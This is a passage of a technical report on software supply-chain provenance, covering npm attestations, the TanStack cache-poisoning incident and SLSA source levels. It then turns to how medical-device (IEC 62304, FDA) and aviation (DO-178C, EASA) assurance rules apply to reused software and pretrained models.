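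Santos-Grueiro tested the rule retrospectively on 41 malicious releases from 12 attacks that used stolen tokens or accounts. Ten of the attacks were on npm and two were on PyPI, where the test used an equivalent rule. The rule caught 17 releases, which came from exactly the five attacks whose targets had previously published attestations.

| Attack | Earlier attestations? | Malicious releases caught |
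|---|---|---|
| ultralytics (2024) | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| nx (2025) | Yes | 8 of 8 |
| chalk and debug (2025) | No | 0 of 2 |
| @ctrl/tinycolor (2025) | No | 0 of 2 |
| LiteLLM and telnyx (2026) | No | 0 of 4 |
| axios (2026) | Yes, through a trusted publisher | 2 of 2 |

These results are probably too favourable. Santos-Grueiro had to reconstruct the records of deleted releases and assumed that the malicious ones had no attestations. An attacker who knew about the rule could also have satisfied it in 15 of the 17 cases. In 13 of them, the attacker would only have had to build the package in their own repository, because the rule checks that provenance exists but not which repository it names.

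The rule can also block legitimate releases. It blocked the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most-downloaded npm packages, and 14 of those failures came from a single release, semver 6.3.1. A maintainer published this genuine security fix by hand in July 2023, after newer releases had started to include provenance. Developers had added an exception for that release in 994 repositories.

A stricter rule would compare the signer's full identity, so that an attacker could not just use another repository. But the identity in the certificate includes the branch or tag, which often changes with every release. Santos-Grueiro found that this rule raised an alert at least once for 75.8% of packages with at least two signed releases. Leaving out the branch or tag cut this to 13.9%.

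Waiting works better against these attacks than either rule. Refusing to install releases less than a day old would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious ones, even without attestations, because somebody usually found the malware within hours. This depends on other people installing new releases sooner, or at least scanning them. It also delays urgent security fixes, so PyPI recommends combining a waiting period with a tool that looks for vulnerabilities. Makers of critical systems already test updates for weeks or months, so they get most of this protection anyway, as long as the waiting period also applies to their developers' computers.

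### TanStack: valid attestations on malicious packages

On 11 May 2026, attackers published malware through TanStack's own release workflow without stealing any maintainer's password or long-lived token. Linsley's *Postmortem* (2026), the maintainers' own account, describes how they did it:

1. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code. A workflow that measures package sizes automatically ran the proposed code, although no maintainer had approved it.
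2. That code put altered files into a cache, where TanStack's workflows keep copies of dependencies to save time. The attacker then withdrew the proposal, but the altered files stayed.
3. Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated change. This started the release workflow, which loaded the altered files and ran them.
4. The attacker's code searched the machine's memory for the token that identifies the workflow to npm and Sigstore.
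5. The code used this token to upload packages directly to npm.

The attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages within six minutes. These versions stole cloud and GitHub credentials and, like Shai-Hulud, spread to other packages the victims maintained. Snyk counted 169 affected packages in all. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was among the companies hit, although outside investigators found no sign of tampering with the code it ships to users.

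The attestations were valid, and they correctly stated that GitHub's machines had run release.yml from TanStack's main branch. A user who checked the builder, repository and workflow would have found the expected values. OSV's security advisory, *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), confirms that the uploads used TanStack's genuine trusted-publishing arrangement and that nobody had modified the release workflow.

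Kurmi (2026), of the security company StepSecurity, reported that the packages had valid attestations at SLSA Build Level 3. The SLSA project replied that npm's provenance reaches only Level 2, because GitHub let one workflow poison another's cache and let build steps reach the signing identity, both of which Level 3 forbids. The correction is right about the specification, and a platform that met Level 3 would have blocked this route of attack. But a specialist company misjudged the level, and ordinary users are unlikely to do better.

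People found the malware by examining the packages, and an outside researcher posted a full analysis about half an hour after the first upload. TanStack had no alarm of its own for unexpected releases. Linsley also thinks the project was lucky. The malware broke the workflow's tests, so the workflow failed and skipped its normal publishing step, but new packages appeared on npm anyway. SLSA suggests watching for releases from failed runs, which would have caught this attack within minutes but would miss a more careful attacker who left the tests working.

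An independent rebuild would have been a better check, because a rebuilder with a clean cache would have produced packages without the malware. Better protection for the token would also help, because trusted publishing does not require anyone to approve each release. Linsley notes that any code running in the workflow could obtain permission to publish. This happened to other projects too. In npm's malware advisories up to September 2026, Santos-Grueiro counted 119 malicious versions of 46 packages that attackers had published through the projects' own trusted publishers, a total that probably includes most of TanStack's 84.

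### How many packages have attestations, and how much they help a rebuilder

Attestations are still rare across the registries as a whole. Solarin and colleagues looked at npm, PyPI, RubyGems (for Ruby) and Crates.io (for Rust), and found that between 2.0% and 6.6% of packages had one on their latest release, depending on the registry. They counted Crates.io's similar trusted-publishing records as attestations. Santos-Grueiro's figures for npm are much higher, at 51.4% of popular packages and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones, but they cover only packages with at least four releases since April 2024, which leaves out the huge number of abandoned ones. A typical product probably falls in between, with attestations for many of its well-known dependencies and few of its obscure ones.

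Solarin and colleagues also tested whether the records make packages easier to rebuild. They tried to rebuild 34,005 packages automatically, using only public information, and accepted a result if it matched the published file apart from harmless details such as timestamps. The table shows their results for packages without attestations, and how much the recorded source commit helped with packages that had them.

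| Registry | Rebuilds completed | Completed rebuilds that matched | Gain from using the recorded commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crates.io | 74.7% | 87.4% | 0.8 points |
| npm | 50.9% | 52.9% | 1.5 points |
| PyPI | 49.1% | 64.6% | 3.6 points |
| RubyGems | 70.9% | 79.4% | −0.9 points |

Multiplying the first two columns for npm gives an overall success rate of about 27%. The rate was about 53% for npm packages with attestations, but the attestations themselves explain little of this difference. When the researchers ignored them and guessed the commit from version labels and dates, they did almost as well on the same packages. Projects that publish attestations seem to have tidier builds in general.

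Knowing the commit is not enough to reproduce a package, because npm's and PyPI's records, unlike Debian's .buildinfo files, do not list the version of every build tool. The rebuild of one Python package differed from the original because the original build had used version 3.2.3 of a compiler and the rebuild used 3.2.6. Researchers also tried repeating the project's own workflow for 210 packages, but this improved the result for only five.

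### Evidence about the source

Even an accurate L3 record doesn't help if the malicious code is already in the source. SLSA's first draft tried to deal with this. The draft's highest level required two people to review each change, according to SLSA's *Requirements*. Version 1.0, released in April 2023, dropped the source requirements to concentrate on builds. Larry Maccherone, a security specialist whom ReversingLabs quoted at the time, predicted that some of them would have to return.

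Requirements for source code returned in SLSA version 1.2 as a separate set of levels, described on its *Source* page. At Source L1, the project uses a version control system, which records each version of the code. At L2, the service that hosts the code must preserve the history and issue signed records of who changed what and when. At L3, the service must also enforce the project's own rules, such as passing tests before a change goes in. At L4, two trusted people must agree to every change on protected branches. If a project suspends a rule, it can claim the rule again only from a new starting point.

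The host summarises all this in an attestation that gives the repository, the commit and the level. Since a build record also identifies a commit, users can match the two and require, for example, a package built at L3 from source reviewed at L4. Such a requirement would have made it harder for the lone insider at SushiSwap to slip in malicious code.

However, the link can fail because some projects' workflows change the source after the build has started. They may update version numbers, save the result as a new commit and publish from that commit. Solarin and colleagues found that the provenance then often identifies the commit that started the workflow rather than the one that produced the package. Users would see a reviewed commit, although the package came from a later one that perhaps nobody had reviewed.

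Source levels would not have stopped the TanStack attack either, because the malicious code arrived through a cache of dependencies and never entered the project's main branch. SLSA's further tracks for dependencies and the build environment are still drafts, according to its *What's new* page. Two-person review also requires two trustworthy people. Many open-source packages have only one maintainer, and at XZ Utils the second maintainer was the attacker.

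## Software of unknown provenance in medical devices

Makers of medical devices often use software without knowing how it was developed. They cannot review every change to an operating system, and some old libraries have no development records. IEC 62304, the main international standard for medical-device software, allows this if the manufacturer states what it needs from the software and works out what would happen if the software failed. The standard mostly requires evidence that the software is fit for its use in the device, whereas attestations and rebuilds provide evidence of what it was built from.

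### What IEC 62304 requires

The International Electrotechnical Commission first published IEC 62304 in 2006, and IEC (2015) combines that text with a later amendment. The standard uses the term "software of unknown provenance", or SOUP, for generally available software that was not developed for use in a medical device, and for older software without adequate development records. Despite the name, SOUP includes well-documented libraries from famous projects. Medical Device HQ's *The illustrated guide to medical device software development and IEC 62304* gives operating systems, databases and libraries as examples, and even a snippet of code from another project at the same company.

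The amount of work depends on the software's safety class, which is the standard's version of an assurance level:

- Class A: a failure cannot lead to an unacceptable risk.
- Class B: a failure could lead to an injury, but not a serious one.
- Class C: a failure could lead to death or serious injury.

When manufacturers choose a class, they can consider safeguards outside the software, such as a valve that limits the flow from a pump. But they must assume the software will fail, because engineers do not agree on how to estimate the probability of failure.

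| What the manufacturer must do for SOUP | Classes |
|---|---|
| Record the title, supplier and exact version of each component | A, B, C |
| Plan how to handle upgrades, bug fixes and the end of support | A, B, C |
| State the functions and performance the device needs from it | B, C |
| State the hardware and software it needs in order to run | B, C |
| Check that the device's design lets it work properly | B, C |
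| Consider its failure as a cause of harm, and review the supplier's published list of known faults | B, C |
| Identify any segregation needed to control risk, and show that it works | C |

The standard calls a list of known faults an anomaly list. The manufacturer has to review the list for the version it uses and decide whether any fault could lead to harm. For example, a fault in a library's printing function does not matter in a device that never prints.

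Segregation means keeping one part of the software from interfering with another, for example by running the two on separate processors. A manufacturer can then use an ordinary operating system for a pump's display and write its own small program to control the motor. This leaves much less SOUP in the part of the software that could kill someone.

These rules offer little protection against the attacks on XZ Utils or TanStack. The record "XZ Utils 5.6.0" would have been accurate for the backdoored release, because a version number, unlike a hash, does not identify a file's exact contents. The backdoor would not have been on any anomaly list until Freund found it. Manufacturers who want evidence of integrity or authorship have to add hashes and signatures themselves.

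### Past use as evidence in IEC 61508 and ISO 26262

IEC 62304 has no rule that accepts SOUP on the grounds that it has worked well elsewhere. Its 2015 amendment lets manufacturers keep using their own older device software partly on the basis of feedback from the market. Two standards from other industries go further and accept past use as evidence for a borrowed component.

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant. It has four safety integrity levels, of which level 4 is the strictest. A company that wants to reuse existing software in a safety function has three routes:

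- It can show that the original developers followed the standard.
- It can show that the software is "proven in use".
- It can assess software whose developers did not follow the standard, which means writing down the missing requirements, analysing how the software could fail and testing it.

The proven-in-use route applies only to software with a clearly limited function. The evidence must come from a specific version used under conditions close to the new ones, and the company must supply analysis and tests as well as the operating record.

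ISO 26262, the standard for cars, has levels from A to D, with D the strictest. A carmaker can qualify an existing software component by specifying what it should do and testing it against that specification, including how it behaves when something goes wrong. It can also make a proven-in-use argument from field data. For level D, the data must support a rate below one safety-relevant incident per billion hours.

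### How many failure-free hours are enough

If a component fails at random at a constant rate of λ failures per hour, the probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). If the rate is higher than λ, the probability is lower.

To show with confidence 1−α that the rate is below λ, the manufacturer needs a record so long that this probability is no more than α:

e^(−λT) = α, so T = −ln(α)/λ

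For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(α) is about 3. The required time is then simply three divided by the failure rate.

| Failure rate to rule out, per hour | Failure-free hours needed at 95% confidence | Time for one device running continuously |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ (limit for IEC 61508 level 1) | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁶ (level 2) | 3 million | 340 years |
| 10⁻⁷ (level 3) | 30 million | 3,400 years |
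| 10⁻⁸ (level 4) | 300 million | 34,000 years |
| 10⁻⁹ (ISO 26262 level D) | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

A hundred devices could accumulate 300,000 hours in about four months, so past use can be reasonable evidence at the lowest level. Three billion hours would take 3,000 devices more than a century. Carmakers have larger fleets, and ISO 26262 requires only 70% confidence, which cuts the requirement to 1.2 billion hours. A million cars that each drive for an hour a day would reach that in a little over three years. A single failure raises the hours needed for 95% confidence by more than half, from 3.0/λ to 4.7/λ.

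These figures also hold only if someone notices and reports every failure and the software does not change. An update that alters the relevant code resets the count of operating hours to zero. Users of open-source libraries rarely report their hours of operation, so there may be no count at all.

The assumption that future use will resemble past use is the hardest to justify. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 after reusing navigation software that had worked on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed faster, so one value became too large for the software to convert. More successful Ariane 4 flights would not have revealed the problem, because they would all have followed a similar path.

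Attackers break this assumption deliberately. The XZ backdoor's only unusual effect for anyone without the attacker's key was to slow down logins. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell medical devices in the country, draws the same distinction in its guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026). It tells manufacturers that they cannot estimate the likelihood of a security incident from historical data and should instead ask how easily someone could exploit a weakness.

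### The FDA's cybersecurity and SBOM requirements

US law sets extra requirements for "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. The FDA interprets the ability to connect broadly and includes devices with a USB port, even if the manufacturer did not intend them to go online.

Before a manufacturer can sell such a device, it has to give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after release. It must issue updates on a regular schedule and fix critical vulnerabilities as soon as possible. It also has to supply a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the device's software components.

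The FDA's February 2026 guidance recommends what these documents should contain. Guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from it has to convince the reviewers in some other way. For each component in the SBOM, the FDA recommends stating whether the supplier still maintains it and when support will end. Manufacturers should also report all known vulnerabilities, how they found them, and what each could do to the device and its patients. They should design out any vulnerability that attackers are already exploiting, as listed in a catalogue kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA.

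The FDA asks for more than IEC 62304 in two ways. Under the standard, manufacturers need to check only the supplier's own list of faults, while the FDA asks for every known vulnerability, whoever reported it. The SBOM should also include the dependencies of dependencies. A hospital with such a list could have searched it for Log4j even if the library was twelve levels down.

In the guidance, the FDA also recommends that manufacturers keep control of the source code for the life of the device in case a supplier disappears. They can do this, for instance, by having an independent party hold a copy. If a supplier will not allow that, the manufacturer should explain how it would update or replace the component.

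### An X-ray triage device with two borrowed components

A hypothetical device looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays and moves suspected cases to the front of the radiologist's queue. Its maker uses an open-source library to decode the image files and downloads a vision model from a model hub. The model's publisher trained it on a large collection of photographs and has not released them. The device maker then fine-tunes the model by training it further on labelled X-rays.

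If the device misses a collapsed lung, it may move other patients ahead of that patient, and the delay could be fatal. The maker therefore puts the software in class C, where all the SOUP requirements apply.

IEC 62304 does not mention pretrained models, but a downloaded model fits its definition of software of unknown provenance (SOUP) fairly well. The model already exists, is generally available, and was not made for a medical device. A fine-tuned version is harder to classify because the device maker has records of the fine-tuning but not of the original training. It seems sensible to treat the downloaded weights as SOUP and the fine-tuning as the maker's own development.

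| Requirement | Image library | Downloaded vision model | Can the maker meet it for the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, maintainers and release number | Name, publisher, revision and hash of the weights | Yes |
| Functions and performance | Decode the listed file formats with exact pixel values in under a second; reject damaged files | Produce features that help to detect a collapsed lung | Only for the fine-tuned model as a whole |
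| Hardware and software | Processor, memory and operating system | Processor type, memory, framework version, image size and numerical precision | Yes |
| Known faults | Bug tracker, release notes and security advisories | Usually a general description of limitations | No |
| Control of failures | Check the image size and compare results with a second decoder | Test on X-rays from several hospitals and monitor results in use | Partly |
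| Segregation | Run it in a separate process with limited memory | Do the same | Only against crashes and malicious code |
| Upgrades | Read the list of changes and repeat the tests | Fine-tune again and repeat the whole clinical test | Yes, at much greater cost |

The requirement for stated functions can be met only if someone can write down what the component should do. This is easy for the library, because an X-ray file has one correct set of pixel values and a test can check the library's output against them exactly. Nobody can write a comparable specification for the thousands of intermediate numbers that the downloaded model computes from an image.

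The maker can set a target for the complete system, such as finding 95% of collapsed lungs in adults X-rayed on three named types of scanner, and then test the system on a sample of X-rays. The test is good evidence of how the system will perform on patients and scanners like those in the sample, but the maker has no specification from which to predict what the model will do with others.

The requirement to review anomaly lists fails most clearly for pretrained models. Model publishers often describe general weaknesses but, unlike developers of software libraries, seldom list the specific faults in each version. IEC 62304 requires manufacturers to review only the lists that suppliers publish, so a manufacturer could write "none published" and perhaps satisfy an auditor without learning anything about the model's faults. If it did find a fault, it would have to retrain the model rather than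 correct a line of code, and retraining could change the model's behaviour on other images.

Segregation protects the rest of the device if the model runs out of memory or its file contains malicious code. It does not help when the model runs normally but gives the wrong answer, because the device's purpose is to act on that answer.

The FDA's questions about support are also harder to answer for a pretrained model. The library's developers may announce how long they will fix bugs, while the publisher of a free model rarely promises any support. The device maker can keep a copy of the weights indefinitely, but this is less useful than a copy of the library's source code, because the maker cannot correct and rebuild the model without the original training data.

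Past use does not fill these gaps. Other people may have downloaded the model millions of times, but most probably use it on photographs, and nobody counts their failures. In any case, a model that misses one collapsed lung in twenty has a failure rate far above those in IEC 61508. The maker needs a safeguard outside the model, here the radiologist who reads every X-ray. If the device only sends alerts and does not reorder the queue, a missed case waits no longer than it would without the device. That design change might also justify a lower safety class.

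### FDA policy on pretrained models

The FDA has no final guidance written for AI-enabled devices in general. Its draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025), covers what manufacturers should include when they apply to sell a device, with sections on data management, the model and its development, validation, and monitoring after release. It includes an example of a model card, a short standard description of a model. The maker of the X-ray device could describe its own fine-tuning under these headings, but could describe the original training only as far as the model's publisher had described it.

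The FDA has been slow to finalize the draft. It put the final version on its second-tier list for fiscal year 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency later moved it up to its top priorities for fiscal 2027, so it was still a draft in October 2026.

In August 2026, the FDA released a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI (models that produce text or other content). According to the FDA's page on the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not set out what evidence the agency will expect. According to a summary by the law firm Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA recognises that many manufacturers will build on other companies'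 foundation models (large pretrained models that developers adapt to many tasks). The manufacturer would have to evaluate the finished device and could not rely on an evaluation of the foundation model alone.

This fits how IEC 62304 treats SOUP, but it leaves the model's origin unexplained. MedTech Dive points out that neither the device maker nor the FDA may know how a third-party model works. To address this, the discussion paper proposes a voluntary "master file" that the model's developer would send to the FDA in confidence. Device makers could refer to the file in their own applications with the developer's permission.

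Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists what the FDA might want in such a file: the model's architecture, the origins of its training data, its known failures in healthcare, and a commitment to announce updates. The known failures would partly substitute for the missing anomaly list, and the data's origins would provide some evidence of derivation. But these would be the developer's own statements, and the device maker might not be able to read them in a confidential file. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) adds that a master file would not authorise the model for any medical use, so the device maker would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness.

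Developers may also see little reason to take part. According to Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, the paper acknowledges their "limited incentive to disclose". A company that sells a general-purpose model to millions of customers would gain little from a few device makers, and disclosure might reveal how it trained the model.

The FDA also asks how manufacturers should detect changes to a model they do not control. This mainly affects devices that send requests to a model on another company's servers, because that company can replace it without warning. Innolitics recommends a contract that fixes the version and requires notice of changes, and has suggested repeating a set of tests every night. A manufacturer that downloads the weights can avoid the problem by keeping the same file and checking its hash.

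Companies are developing generative AI devices before the rules are final. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes two generative products that draft reports on chest X-rays. In 2026, both received the FDA's Breakthrough Device designation, which is meant to speed up development and review but does not permit a company to sell the device.

### Aidoc's cleared device and its foundation model

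In January 2026 the FDA cleared a triage product that the Israeli company Aidoc built on a foundation model. The product examines CT scans of the chest, abdomen and pelvis for 11 conditions, including appendicitis and liver injuries, and alerts specialists to suspected cases. According to the public summary (FDA, 2026), Aidoc fine-tuned the algorithm from the foundation model, and the algorithm is "locked", meaning that it does not keep learning in use.

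Aidoc tested the product on 1,769 scans from six US sites, with 280 scans for each condition. Three senior radiologists decided the correct answers. The product flagged 94.0% to 99.3% of the positive cases and left 95.7% to 99.3% of the negative ones unflagged, depending on the condition. The test scans came from different periods or sites than the scans used to train the algorithm.

A record of cases without a miss has the same limits as a record of hours without a failure. At its most sensitive setting, the product found all 146 cases of diverticulitis, an inflammation of the bowel. The FDA summary gives a 95% confidence interval of 97.5% to 100% for the detection rate, so the product could still miss as many as one case in 40.

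About half of the test scans for each condition were positive, a far higher share than a hospital would see. If one scan in fifty showed appendicitis, about half of the appendicitis alerts would be false at the reported accuracy. That may be acceptable because the product does not remove or delay any scan in the normal queue, and specialists still read the full images. The device maker in the X-ray example could use the same safeguard.

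The summary contains much less about derivation. It mentions an SBOM, security testing and the labelled scans used for training, but does not describe the foundation model's training data, so readers cannot tell whether that data included scans from the test sites. Aidoc's legal basis for comparison was its own earlier tool for detecting tears in the aorta, which it had also fine-tuned from a foundation model.

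Aidoc may have given the FDA more information in confidence. In its press release, Aidoc (2026) describes the foundation model as "self-developed", so the company should have the training records that the maker of the X-ray device lacks. Aidoc could investigate a fault by going back to the original data and, if necessary, train a corrected model.

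## Aviation's rules for reused software and trained models

Aircraft makers have less freedom to reuse software than makers of medical devices, who can use software with no development records if they control what happens when it fails. Under DO-178C, the main standard for software on aircraft, reused software has to meet the same objectives as new software, and the company that installs it has to fill any gaps in its records. Much of the required evidence consists of links between written requirements and lines of code, which a trained network does not have. European regulators and an international committee have therefore drafted a substitute called learning assurance, which relies on records of the training and tests of the finished model. A company that downloads a pretrained model can supply only part of this evidence.

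### How DO-178C links code to requirements

RTCA, a US standards organisation, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, published the software standard DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe) in 2011. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both accept the standard as a way to get software approved. Safety engineers first work out what a failure could do to the aircraft. The severity of that failure determines the software's assurance level and how much the developer has to demonstrate.

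| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Number of objectives | Code that the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: usually the loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every condition, shown to affect its decision independently |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major: much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 62 | Every statement |
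| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 26 | No requirement |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | No requirement |

Level A has only nine more objectives than level C, but someone independent of the developer has to verify 30 of level A's objectives, compared with 5 of level C's.

Suppose an aircraft has to warn its pilots when fuel runs low. A high-level software requirement specifies that the warning must appear when either tank has held less than 500 kilograms for three seconds. Low-level requirements then describe the timer and the comparison in enough detail for a programmer to write the code directly. Developers record which code implements each requirement and which tests check it. An auditor can follow these links in either direction to check that every requirement has been implemented and that all of the code serves a requirement.

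Coverage analysis helps with the second check. Developers write tests from the requirements, run them and measure which code ran. Code that never ran points to a missing test or requirement, or to a function nobody asked for. A backdoor in the source code could show up this way, since no requirement would lead a tester to trigger it.

At level A, the tests also have to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For "warn if fuel is low and the engines are running", three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the first true, and one with only the second true. A decision with n conditions typically needs about n + 1 tests, whereas testing every combination would take 2ⁿ.

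### Reused software, commercial software and tools

DO-178C allows a company to reuse software from an earlier aircraft, but the company has to examine any changes to the code, the aircraft it runs on, its function or the tools used to compile it. If the new use requires a higher software level, the company also has to produce the extra evidence required for that level.

Commercial off-the-shelf software has to meet the same objectives. If the supplier's records are incomplete, the aircraft maker can reverse engineer the missing requirements and design from the code. This is expensive, so some suppliers sell operating systems with the evidence for DO-178C. A company can also propose the software's service history as evidence, but the number of failure-free hours needed makes this hard at the higher software levels. Reused software often does more than the aircraft needs, and the company has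 to show that the unused functions cannot run by accident.

A tool used to build or test software must also be qualified, meaning shown to work correctly, if it replaces or automates a step that DO-178C requires and nobody checks its output. A companion standard, DO-330, explains how to qualify tools at five levels, with level 1 the strictest. A program that generates source code for level A software needs level 1, because its mistakes could end up in the aircraft's software. A tool that only measures test coverage needs level 5, because at worst it could fail to reveal a mistake.

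Most developers test the compiled program instead of qualifying their compiler, so the tests can catch the compiler's mistakes as well as their own. At level A they must also examine any compiled instructions that do not correspond to the source code. These checks are meant to find accidental errors, and a deliberate compiler attack like Thompson's could stay dormant during the tests.

### Where a trained network breaks the chain

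The program that runs a neural network on an aircraft is conventional software that mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and developers can trace it to requirements. But the behaviour that matters comes from the weights, which are set by training. A network that finds runways in camera images could have millions of weights, and no engineer can point to the ones that implement "detect a runway three kilometres away". SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on a planned standard for machine learning, acknowledges that the low-level design of a trained model is "not directly traceable to functional needs".

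Coverage analysis also fails for neural networks. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage. Full coverage is therefore almost no evidence that the network is free of unintended behaviour.

The existing rules still work for the least critical systems. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, found that a machine-learning system could meet every objective of the current standards if the development workflow met certain assumptions. Level D makes this easier because it requires neither low-level requirements nor coverage analysis. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) presents a system as certifiable at level C, which requires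 both.

### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

In March 2024, EASA published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, which sets out a replacement for the missing links. The paper gives companies guidance on what EASA will probably expect, and it covers systems that assist people or share tasks with them. Its central idea is learning assurance, a planned set of steps for finding and correcting errors in the learning process. These steps are meant to show that the model meets its requirements and handles inputs it has not seen before.

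Aviation engineers draw ordinary development as a V, with requirements and design going down one side and tests coming up the other. Learning assurance adds a second V, so the process looks like a W:

1. The developer writes requirements for the model and defines its operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which it has to work. For a runway detector these might include visibility, time of day and angle of approach.
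2. The developer collects and labels data that represents those conditions, and splits it into sets for training, validation and testing.
3. The developer trains the model and checks it against the requirements, using the test data.
4. The developer converts the trained model into an inference model, the version that will run on the aircraft.
5. The developer tests the inference model, including on the aircraft's own type of computer.
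6. The developer goes back over the data and the tests to confirm that they cover the whole domain.

For trained models, the operational design domain partly replaces the traceability used for ordinary code. An auditor cannot trace a requirement to particular weights, but can ask whether the developer tested the model in all the conditions it will meet. For the final check, EASA expects tests to cover all pairs of the domain's parameters. If a runway detector has ten parameters, each divided into five ranges, there are 45 pairs of parameters and 1,125 pairs of ranges. Testing every combination of all ten parameters would take nearly ten million cases. Covering the pairs is practical, but it can miss a fault that appears only when three conditions coincide, such as low sun, a wet runway and a steep approach.

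The training software has a role like a compiler's because it produces the weights used in flight. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA wants developers to qualify this software if they claim that the training itself reliably produces a safe model, but prefers that they rely on it as little as possible and verify the trained model. This is the usual approach to compilers, but it is weaker for neural networks because testers have only a sample of situations to test against, not the detailed requirements they would have for a compiled program.

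The second V, from the trained model to the aircraft, is closer to ordinary engineering. Objective IMP-06 requires the developer to verify that converting the model has not harmed its properties. IMP-07 covers differences between the training computers and those used for verification. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) proposes a precise definition of what the conversion must preserve. In its evaluation, converted models could satisfy the same properties as the originals even at lower numerical precision or on an embedded computer. The conversion starts from a description of the finished model that leaves out training settings such as the learning rate, so a company could do this work for a model that somebody else trained.

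### EASA's objectives for reused models

EASA expects some companies to build on open-source or commercial models and gives three objectives for them.

Objective RU-01 requires the company to do an impact assessment before it puts the model into a system. The company compares the model's original purpose, operating conditions and performance with what the new system needs. It also considers whether adequate technical documentation is available, whether the licence allows the use, and what assurance level the new use requires.

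Objective RU-02 is a functional analysis to confirm that a commercial model suits the requirements and design of the new system.

Objective RU-03 requires the company to analyse the functions it will not use and prepare to deactivate them. This copies DO-178C's treatment of unused code, but is much harder to apply to a network. If a model has separate output layers for detecting aircraft and ships, engineers can remove one of them. But most of what a network has learned is spread over weights also used for other things. Engineers also cannot deactivate a function they do not know about, such as a backdoor.

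The concept paper then states which of the other objectives apply. The table compares an off-the-shelf model used as is with one the company trains further, which EASA calls transfer learning.

| Stage | Off-the-shelf model | Transfer learning |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements and design | DA-02 to DA-10 apply | DA-02 to DA-10 apply |
| Data | DM-01 to DM-05 and DM-07 apply, but only to the test data | DM-01 to DM-07 apply, possibly without DM-05 |
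| Learning | The supplier's documentation can satisfy LM-03 to LM-08 and LM-11; most of the others apply | LM-01 to LM-15 apply |
| Conversion | IMP-01 to IMP-05 apply if the company converts the model itself | IMP-01 to IMP-05 apply |
| Testing the inference model | IMP-06 to IMP-11 apply | IMP-06 to IMP-11 apply |

These rules are more lenient than DO-178C in one respect. A company that uses an off-the-shelf model has to collect good test data but does not have to show that the original training data met the data objectives. The learning objectives are harder to meet, because if the supplier's documentation is not detailed enough to satisfy LM-03 to LM-08 and LM-11, those objectives apply in full to the company, even though it did not do the training.

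LM-04 is a good example. It requires a quantified limit on how much worse the model might perform on new inputs than it did in development. One simple way to get such a limit uses an independent test set. If the company tests the model on n random examples from its operating conditions, then with confidence 1−δ the true error rate exceeds the measured one by no more than

√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

For 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, this comes to 1.2 percentage points. Reducing it to 0.1 points would take about 1.5 million examples. The formula doesn't involve the training data, so it can be computed for a borrowed model, but it holds only if the test examples played no part in training. A company that downloads a model trained on undisclosed images can't rule out that some of its test images were among them, unless it collects new ones after the model's release.

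Configuration management raises a similar problem. Objective CM-01 requires version control, archiving and reproducibility, and EASA anticipates that developers will keep the training data and the tools that processed it under control. The objective also applies to off-the-shelf models, especially to the versions of the model and its documentation. A company that downloads a model can archive the file, but it cannot archive training data it never had. The objective also does not specify how closely a repeated training run must match the original.

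These gaps remain after transfer learning. EASA notes that engineers generally freeze the network's early layers during this step, so much of the final model may still depend on the original training data.

A model that has already passed certification is easier to reuse. The concept paper adapts DO-178C's guidance on previously developed software and describes what a company has to redo after different kinds of changes.

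| Change | EASA's example | Main work to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Installation | A function approved for one airport moves to another | Data collection, and most of the learning and implementation objectives |
| Application | A detector of aircraft has to find drones | Nearly everything |
| Development environment | The developer adopts a newer version of the training software | Learning and implementation, with no new data |
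| Inference platform | The model moves to a different computer | Implementation and parts of the design |

If the model needs a higher assurance level than before, EASA suggests reverse engineering any missing records. This works for ordinary software because engineers can recover much of a program's design from its code, but nobody can reliably reconstruct a full training set from a model's weights.

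### From guidance to rules

EASA began to turn this guidance into rules on 10 November 2025, when it published the proposal NPA 2025-07. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. The specifications do not depend on a particular technology or branch of aviation.

EASA's statements in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* indicate that the proposal keeps the main parts of Issue 02. Developers would have to define the operational domain, show that their data represents it, keep the training and test sets independent, and be able to trace where the data came from. Models could not keep learning in service, so developers would have to train new versions offline and introduce them through a controlled process. EASA would also limit how critical an AI system can be, at least at first. Users of pretrained models could find the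 traceability requirement difficult to meet if the publishers withhold their training data.

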